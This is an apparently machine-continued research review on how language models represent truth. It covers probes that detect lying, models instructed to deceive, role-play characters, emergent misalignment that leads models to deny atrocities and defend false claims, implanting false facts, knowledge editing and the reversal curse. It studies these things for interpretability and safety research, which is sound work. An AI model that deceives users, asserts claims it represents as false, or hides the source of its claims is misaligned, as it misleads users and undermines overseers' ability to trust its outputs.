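*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined disagreements between a model's output and a probe's classification, which can make the model appear to be lying. It found three kinds. In confabulation, the model answers confidently while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's output is more accurate on others. Only a small number of disagreements were what the paper calls deception, in which the probe and the output confidently contradict each other.

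The paper attributes most disagreements between the probe and the model's output to different prediction pathways, not to a hidden intention to give a wrong answer. The probe and the output can use different information from the same activations, so a disagreement doesn't show that the network stores falsehoods separately, or even that it retrieved the true answer.

A probe that predicts the output correctly can also mislead about when the model settled on it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would answer "True" or "False" under three instructions, including one to deceive. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, and the paper concludes that the models encode their final decision relatively early. But a model that always lies answers "True" exactly when the statement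 is false, so a probe trained only on its lies could predict every answer by reversing the truth value, even at a layer where the instruction had not yet had any effect. Training a probe on honest runs and testing it on lying ones, as Campbell and colleagues did, is a better way to find when the switch happens.

### What a falsehood costs at run time

Because a transformer's depth is fixed, a one-token lie takes as much computation as a one-token truth when the prompts are the same length. However, the number of components that have to work correctly to produce the answer can differ.

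Lying on instruction seems to be harder for a model than answering the same questions plainly. The prompts that made LLaMA-2-70b-chat lie tended to work poorly on the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied readily in later studies.

Some lies also used extra tokens. When Campbell and colleagues told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about a false statement, it often wrote a filler phrase such as "That's simple!" before saying that the statement was true. When the statement was true, it tended to say "False!" straight away. Both answers were lies, so lying alone can't explain the extra tokens.

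True answers can require the extra step too. When Yang and colleagues asked models where an object was from another person's point of view, the direction for left and right reversed across the layers much as the truth direction had, although the answers were correct. Similarly, to judge that "Paris is not in Japan" is true, a model has to combine a mismatch with a "not". In each case, the extra step transforms information that the network has already represented.

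A network that has stored a myth directly needs no such transformation to output it, so the myth would take up extra capacity in the weights but add no computation at run time.

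## Whether role-play and fine-tuning change what a model represents as true

An instruction to lie changes a few answers, but a model can also play a character with a whole set of outdated views, or be fine-tuned to repeat a false claim in every conversation. Role-play and fine-tuning might change only the model's output and leave its stored facts intact, or they might give it a second answer that it uses in some contexts. Fine-tuning might also replace the true answer, which a prompt can't do because prompting doesn't change the weights.

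| What changed | Truth signal for the false claim | The true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The output only | Still marks the claim as false | Returns when the role or instruction ends |
| A second answer was added | Depends on the context | Returns in some contexts or with a suitable prompt |
| The true answer was replaced | Marks the claim as true in every context | No prompt brings it back |

Researchers often call these stored answers beliefs, as shorthand for what probes and behaviour indicate.

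### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light waves. Both sets are false today, so they differ in whether the character would accept them but not in whether they are true.

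The researchers produced the characters in four ways. They described the character in a prompt, gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life without naming the person, or fine-tuned the model on 300 replies written in character. The fourth and most intensive method, character training, taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then fine-tuned it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

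They compared these with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, their Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none.

To measure changes in the truth signal, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The lift is how far a false claim moves up this scale. They also put each false claim into the model's reply and challenged the claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

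| Llama 3.3 70B | Lift | Claims defended, % | Claims used in later reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's replies | +0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, 98.4% of the model's answers to questions about its identity were in character, so the small lift doesn't mean that it failed to adopt the character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow and that emergent misalignment changes more of what the model represents as true.

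The three lifts measure slightly different things. The figure for emergent misalignment covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, whereas the figure for fine-tuning covers outdated beliefs. Elsewhere, the paper gives the +0.124 for character training as the difference between the changes for believed and rejected falsehoods, at an earlier layer. The outdated beliefs averaged +0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have started at about +0.38 rather than 0, probably because they are more plausible than the false statements that set the scale.

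### How a large gap can accompany a small lift

Another of the paper's results seems to contradict the conclusion that role-play is shallow. Under every method, the probe came to favour the falsehoods that the character would have believed over those the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues call this the protection gap and calculate it as

$$(s'_B - s_B) - (s'_R - s_R)$$

where $s_B$ and $s_R$ are the average probe scores for believed and rejected falsehoods before the model adopts the character, and $s'_B$ and $s'_R$ are the scores afterwards. At layer 56 the gap was +0.86 for prompting, +0.46 for biographical examples, +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training. It was positive for all 15 characters under the first three methods and for 14 under character training.

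These are raw probe scores, not positions on the scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.93 does not mean that the claims moved almost all the way to true. Adding a character to the prompt tends to lower the scores of all statements, so a gap can appear when believed falsehoods simply fall less than the statements they are compared with. The changes at layer 30 show this.

| Statements | Change with prompting | Change with fine-tuning |
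|---|---|---|
| True, and accepted in the character's time | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, but believed by the character | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and rejected by the character | −1.88 | −1.67 |

After fine-tuning, the falsehoods the character believed were almost exactly where they started, while the ones it rejected had fallen by 1.67, leaving a gap of 1.60. A gap this large means that the character affects how the model represents different falsehoods, but the believed ones came no closer to being marked as true.

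For ordinary fine-tuning, the gap also depends on how the researchers measured it. When they retrained the probe on the fine-tuned model and used the 0-to-1 scale, the gap at layer 56 was effectively zero (−0.029). The same method gave +0.201 for character training.

In Llama, the character's identity accounts for only part of the gap. The gap at layer 30 was +0.88 with biographical examples from the right person, +0.67 with examples from the other characters, and +0.33 with encyclopaedia-style facts about unrelated subjects. Much of the effect may therefore come from a general historical setting. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only examples from the right person produced a positive gap.

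These results fit a model that has a single store of facts and a variable for whose view it is expressing. With 95.2% accuracy, a separate probe distinguished falsehoods that people of the period believed from those they rejected, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model evidently represents what those people would have accepted as well as what is true. To check that role-play changes only the output, researchers could follow the in-character conversation with a question addressed to a modern scientist, which the model should immediately answer truthfully.

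### Defending a claim without believing it

The 56% defence rate under emergent misalignment covers 390 false claims in 13 categories, including harmless claims such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The model defended claims in every category at high rates, although the truth scores of neutral factual claims had risen by only 0.01. Defending a claim is therefore not a reliable sign that the model represents it as true.

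The same model defended true statements only 35% of the time, so a general refusal to back down doesn't explain the result either. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning on bad advice made the model more likely to end up with a wrong answer. When challenged, a model with this tendency would defend falsehoods and give up truths, even if its stored facts hadn't changed.

After character training, the model was more selective. It defended 62.3% of the falsehoods its character would have believed but only 13.5% of those the character would have rejected. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This looks more like a second set of answers than a general tendency to be wrong. But Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's prompt in place for these tests. If the model still denied modern facts without the prompt, or when playing someone else,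 that would suggest the new answers had begun to replace the old ones.

Emergent misalignment seems to involve more than the amount of training. Llama defended 45.8% of false claims after fine-tuning on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, but 3.3% after fine-tuning on the same number of replies by the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The change may be easy to reverse, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of good examples could remove the misalignment almost immediately. This quick reversal depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, but even with those controlled, models could still switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behavior as the training data changed. A model that had lost its original answers would probably need more retraining than this.

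### When the truth direction rotates

Fine-tuning can change the direction that best separates true from false, which makes scores from before and after hard to compare. In the misaligned Llama model, the new truth direction was about 55 degrees from the old one (a cosine of about 0.58). Moving one unit along the new direction therefore changes the old probe's score by only about 0.58 units. The old probe's score also changes with some movements that don't affect the new probe's score.

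Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. This keeps the probe accurate, but it means each model is measured with a different probe. As a check, they also scored the fine-tuned models with the original probe and scale.

| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | Original probe and scale | Retrained probe and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: lift for denials of atrocities | +0.48 | +0.29 |
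| Character training: protection gap | +0.04 | +0.201 |

The increase under emergent misalignment appears with both the original and the retrained probe, so retraining did not cause it. With character training, the original probe shows almost no gap. The gap rose to +0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction but refitted the scale to the trained model, so the sign of the effect is more reliable than its size.

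The original scale has a weakness too, because it counts any general shift in the activations as a change in truth. Such shifts are common after narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. The differences alone revealed much about the training material, including implanted false facts. Refitting the scale largely removes a shift that affects all statements equally, and the denials of atrocities still rose far more than neutral claims on the refitted scale.

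Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the rotation itself indicates a changed worldview, and contrast the cosine of 0.58 with one of 0.97 after ordinary character fine-tuning. But the 0.97 was measured at layer 30. At layer 56, the average was 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training, so character training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did. Different training data can also make two probes differ, even if the model hasn't changed. Training two probes on separate samples from the same model would show how much rotation this alone causes.

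### Truth signals that flip during a conversation

A prompt can sometimes completely reverse the truth signal, as in the chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had tried to rule out that the direction tracked whichever answer the model was supposed to give. In a warm-up experiment, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, and its readings for basic science questions also reversed. They then refitted the direction on both ordinary and opposite-day examples so that this instruction no longer reversed the readings, but those for the chakra answers still flipped.

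The weights did not change during these conversations, so the model can't have lost the true answers. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change to suit the role the model is playing. When the model later criticised its own claims, the readings moved part of the way back. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect, even one about a civilisation inside the sun. The flips were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

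It is unclear why these conversations reversed the truth signal when the historical characters barely raised it. A long conversation in which the model has already made the false claims may be a stronger cue than a description of Darwin. The studies also differed in method. Lampinen and colleagues measured activations at a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, while Sturgeon and colleagues usually put the statement in the user's message. This difference probably isn't enough to explain the results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements.

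Researchers could test this by measuring the same claim twice in one conversation, once as the character's answer and once as a statement from an independent encyclopaedia. If the measurement flipped only for the character's answer, the direction would be tracking what the character accepts. If it flipped for both, the conversation would have changed how the model evaluates the claim itself, but only while the conversation remained in the prompt.

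### Implanting a false fact

In role-play, a model speaks for someone else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make false facts part of the model's own knowledge. They compared persuasive prompts, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as though the fact were true. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

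Claims introduced through direct edits mostly failed to carry over to related tasks. Claims introduced through prompts or training on documents carried over well, but prompted models often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept them, even after being told to reason from first principles or debating another model.

Standard truth probes did not detect this difference. After prompting or fine-tuning on documents, they usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most implausible claims. The prompted model still had its original weights, so its stored fact was intact even though the probe marked it as false. The same probe result after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that training replaced the stored fact.

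Slocum and colleagues then used a stricter test in Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained probes to find any direction that marked implanted falsehoods as false while still marking truths as true. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all five about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model had no stored facts about the later events, so only the three missed falsehoods about earlier events could have replaced something it already represented as true. The model may not disbelieve even the false facts that the probes caught, because the invented documents contained unusual wording that a probe could detect instead of falsehood.

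The gravity example looks most like a case where training added an answer without removing the old one. The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the same claim. It had kept enough of the correct physics to recognise the error, and the task determined which version it used.

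Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training can also suppress a mismatch signal without removing the fact behind it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of claims, each stated in a special tag at the start of the prompt. When they put new false claims in the tag, the model used them without citing the prompt on 9% of simple questions before training and 86% after training on 10,000 claims.

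They also used a refined version of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. In the original model, a false claim in the tag raised the count well above normal. In the trained model, the count was about as low as it was for true claims. But when the tag was removed, the trained model was no more likely to assert the false claim than before training. The false answer therefore depended on the tag, and the model could still give the true one.

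This trained model gave up its claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag, but warn that this could teach it to hide the source of a claim without changing what it believes. The reward can't explain the low count of falsity words, which appeared before they added it.

### Telling a coherent story or giving an instruction

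If a coherent false account is easier to store than an isolated contradiction, it might also displace the true answer more fully. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this in Qwen3.6-27B with 12 facts. For each fact, they generated one set of false training examples by telling a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and another by giving a model a detailed description of a world where the false version was true. They removed these prompts from the examples before training.

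The measure, called "surviving belief", is the average probe score for the true version minus the average for the false version. After training on the instructed replies, all the models asserted the false version, but for many the difference was still positive, meaning the probe still favoured the truth. After training on the coherent story, most of the differences were negative. Training on the same false claim can therefore produce similar answers but different probe scores, depending on how the text presents the claim.

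The models with larger surviving margins also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. On one set of questions, the correlation was 0.96 after the researchers excluded an outlier about Pluto. For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story caused less misalignment than the instructed replies. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that models become misaligned by asserting something they still represent as false.

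Their other main experiment makes this explanation less certain. They fine-tuned models on increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. As the training answers became more wrong, the truth probe became less able to separate them from correct ones. So the probe lost the distinction in the most misaligned models here but kept it in those of the single-fact experiment. However, the models still preferred the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, which is evidence that training had not erased the correct answers.

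### Recovering the original fact

Researchers can test for replacement more directly by trying to recover the old answer. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) edited facts in three models by directly rewriting their weights. They then trained a short prefix of 16 artificial word vectors to restore the original answers to 1,000 edited facts, and tested it on another 1,000. Averaged over the models and editing methods, the prefix restored the model's original top answer in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a prefix made of ordinary text.

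The prefix can't have contained the answers to the second set of facts, so the edited weights must still have held most of the information needed to produce them. In these cases, editing added a false answer and made the true one harder to produce. Some of the original answers may have been easy to infer from other clues, such as a person's native language from their name, but the edited model still needed a way to produce them.

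Changes to the weights give a similar result. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that switching off one small set of weights restored the original answers for over 80% of the edits used to find the set and 70% of new ones. This is close to the deletion test for separate stores, since switching off the weights behind the false answer left the true one intact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes prompts that make some edited models return to the original answer without a specially trained prefix or further changes to their weights. It traces the effect partly to late attention steps that bring the original knowledge back to the final token.

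Slocum and colleagues found direct editing to be the shallowest method, so these results may not apply to models trained on thousands of coherent documents. They stored their fine-tuning in an adapter, and removing an adapter always restores the original model, so doing that wouldn't show whether the fine-tuning had replaced the original facts. A better test would be to leave the adapter in place, train a prefix to recover the original answers for some of the implanted facts, and then try it on the others. Researchers would also need to try a prefix on a model that had never learned the original facts, to see how many answers it could recover by guessing. If the fine-tuned model did no better, that would be much stronger evidence of replacement than a reversed truth probe.

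## Whether trained models have one consistent picture of the world

Comparing one consistent fact store with separate stores for truths and falsehoods assumes that a model stores each true fact once, in a form it can use to answer any question that depends on that fact. But the model may store some facts several times, or in forms it can use for only some of those questions. Its store of truths would then already be partly divided, and an extra entry for a common myth would not be unusual.

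Researchers test whether a model has one consistent picture of the world by checking whether its answers agree. A model is consistent under paraphrase if it gives the same answer to "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "What was Marie Curie's birthplace?" A model that answers "Warsaw" is consistent under logical implication only if it also answers "yes" when asked whether she was born in Poland. It is consistent across tasks if it uses the same city when it answers a quiz question, writes her biography and sorts scientists by birthplace.

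### Rewording a question

Two correct answers agree whether or not they come from the same stored information, so mistakes are more informative. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-4o makes consistent mistakes. The model made the same mistakes when the prompt was reworded or translated, but often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. They suggest that its answers may not reflect a single world model.

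The stable mistakes suggest that gpt-4o doesn't store a separate answer for each wording or language, which would use a lot of capacity for no benefit. The inconsistent mistakes are harder to interpret. If a model gives populations of 2 million for one city and 3 million for another, but ranks the first as larger, it might have stored the ranking separately, or it might have one number for each city and compare them badly.

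*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also found that wording made little difference. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Some questions followed the source text closely and others used more natural language. None of the 104 statistical comparisons showed a significant effect of phrasing.

Some older models were less consistent. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) reports that models such as Mistral-7B and GPT-3 could switch from agreeing with a statement to disagreeing when it was slightly reworded, most often on controversies and misconceptions. People disagree about these subjects in the training text, so a small change in wording may have led the model to imitate a different kind of writer.

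### Asking for a fact in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film often can't name the film's director, even though the answer follows from what it learned. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, with 30 paraphrases of each, all in the same order. They also included other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed.

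| Order in the training text | Correct when asked in the same order, % | Correct when asked in reverse, % |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the researchers prompted the model with a description that had only followed the name in training, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores in the weights. *DiffER* (2026) explains the failure with the key-value account of feed-forward layers. On this account, a director's name is a key that retrieves their film, but reaching the film doesn't activate that key.

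Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. People probably describe Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother far more often than they describe Tom Cruise as her son.

The gap between direct and reverse recall is much smaller in newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When it wrote out its reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. But GPT-5 may have read many of these facts in both orders, so its scores don't show that it can reverse a link it learned in only one order.

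A model that has learned a link in only one direction can also use reasoning to answer the reverse question. To work out which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it could list likely bands and retrieve each one's first venue until it reached Oasis. The same shortcut weakens another of Calderon and colleagues' arguments. They found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and concluded that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it. But when "Oasis" is among the options, a model can answer using only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk.

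Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse, so it isn't a fixed limit of neural networks. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, which uses every word twice.

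Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether successful fixes make a model store a fact as one shared entry or as two separate ones. They trained models to fill in blanks, so that a model sometimes had to predict the first name in a sentence from the second. On reverse questions about invented celebrities, Gemma-3 4B answered 45% correctly and BERT-Large answered 86%. Both scored 0% when the first name was never blanked out in training, so the models had to practise predicting in the reverse direction to answer these questions.

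The researchers then compared the feed-forward activations that each model used to answer a question and its reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier given the change in activations between two facts couldn't tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they store each direction separately. The evidence is suggestive, but a question and its reverse have different answers, so their activations would differ somewhat even if the models stored both directions together. The classifier could also have missed a nonlinear connection, as the researchers acknowledge.

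If they are right, models store some true facts twice. Take 10,000 composers with one famous work each. A list of which composer wrote which work takes $\log_2 10{,}000! \approx 118{,}500$ bits, and a person can read it in either direction. A network with one-way links needs about another 118,500 bits to go from works back to composers. The need to save storage would not by itself predict this duplication. It makes more sense if the network also needs to save computation, because using one-way links in reverse could mean trying thousands of composers. A model that fails the reverse question has stored the fact only once, without the reverse link that its training text rarely required.

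### Changing a fact and its consequences

When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence changed too. If a model derives these facts from his team, editing his team in the model should update them all. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a benchmark called RippleEdits, counting only successful edits and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand.

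After edits with ROME, a method that rewrites feed-forward weights, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5% of questions about the logical consequences of an edit and about 38% of questions that combined the edited fact with another fact. In all the models and methods tested, edits carried over much better to other names for the same subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8%. For example, an edit about Prince's siblings usually also applied to "Prince Roger Nelson".

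That could mean the two names share an entry, but a simpler explanation is that the model repeats the new answer, which is always correct for questions about another name. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that 31.9% of the benchmark's propagation questions have an answer that appears word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get these right by repetition.

Newer editing methods haven't solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits about popular subjects, and two recent methods got only 21% and 26% of the logical consequences right. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical methods made 62.5% of the required changes but also altered 64.7% of the related facts that should have stayed the same.

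As with reversal, models do better when the new fact is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question, without changing any weights. In LLaMA-7B, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds written-out reasoning to the prompt to help models apply an edit to related questions, though it notes that questions requiring more steps are generally harder for edited models.

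A model might store Messi's league separately from his team, to avoid having to infer one from the other. If so, it should still give the old league after an edit to his team. When Cohen and colleagues examined failures after ROME edits, the models had returned the original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In the rest, they gave some other wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer. Many failures therefore look like damage from the edit rather than evidence of a second entry. Fine-tuning on invented documents spread implanted claims to related tasks much better than direct edits did, which also suggests that the editing method causes some of the failures.

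### Maps and detours

A model can also give good answers without having a consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted a legal turn, and probes could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' activations.

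The researchers then looked for two kinds of inconsistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different intersections, it should allow different continuations. The researchers also sometimes replaced the model's next turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, which forced the taxi off its chosen route.

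| Routes in the training text | Treats two routes to the same place alike (score out of 1) | Tells different places apart (score out of 1) | Completes a valid route with 10% detours, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |

The model trained on random walks could tell different places apart, but it often treated one intersection as two when different routes led to it. The model seems to have learned parts of the map several times, once for each way of reaching them. The models trained on shortest routes rarely needed a full map, because their training text never showed a driver recovering from a wrong turn. In a similar test, a model trained on artificial games of Othello was consistent, while one trained on championship games was not. A model's consistency seems to depend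 on whether its training text covers enough unusual situations for inconsistency to cause prediction errors.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a later analysis of the taxi models, suggests that duplication is only part of the explanation. It moved the destination further away while keeping the two opening routes the same. The score for treating the routes alike fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although in 99.8% of cases the activations still encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes. The model evidently represented the two routes as ending at the same place, but then failed to track its position as the journey continued.

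Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated the two sets alike. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), which tested a related task, the more recent reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were better than open-weight models at using the structure of a small world described in the prompt, especially when its locations formed a line.

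### Partial models and faulty retrieval

One response to results like these, argued in the forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, is that language models have many partial models of the world and choose among them by context. The post notes that people use partial models too. For example, a biologist thinking about a hormone uses rules of thumb about hormones instead of working through the chemistry. But people usually have some idea of which model applies, while language models, according to the post, have "a bunch of fragments" and switch between them without keeping the results coherent.

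A commenter objected to one of the post's examples, in which GPT-3.5 answered a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the Harry Potter books. The answer made clear that bludgers were fictional, so the model could evidently distinguish fiction from reality. The commenter attributed invented answers to fine-tuning that rewards a model for attempting an answer rather than admitting ignorance. The post's author accepted that partial models don't explain everything.

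Having many partial models doesn't necessarily waste space. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm. Heuristics that cover different sums may overlap very little. Duplication arises only when several partial models use the same fact and each stores its own copy.

The main alternative is that a model's stored knowledge is consistent but its retrieval is unreliable. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. They counted a fact as known if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, the share fell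 to 11% or 12%.

In models designed for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found a similar pattern by giving models the first token of the answer. This fixed about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix, but only 27% to 34% of the others. When a model answers wrongly, therefore, it often has the right answer stored.

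However, this doesn't show that the store is consistent. The passages in the encoding test averaged more than 100 words, so a model could pass using a link tied to the specific text. The test was also easier by design, because a model needed to succeed at only one of two tasks to pass, but had to answer all four questions to count as knowing the fact. Calderon and colleagues themselves suggest that how models store facts remains tied to how they learned them, which is close to the partial-models view.

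The two explanations predict different mistakes. If retrieval fails at random, the wrong answers should vary between attempts, and reasoning should often correct them. If a model has separate entries for different tasks, its answer should be stable within each task, even if it contradicts the answers it gives in other tasks. The mistakes that Wolfram and Schein found in gpt-4o fit separate entries slightly better, since they persisted through rewording but often changed with the task. But a single stored fact could produce the same pattern if each task introduced its own systematic error. A deletion test could distinguish the two explanations.

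The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested could retrieve 10% to 20% of the facts only with reasoning. A model that doesn't store such a fact in a second form has to generate extra tokens every time someone asks for it.
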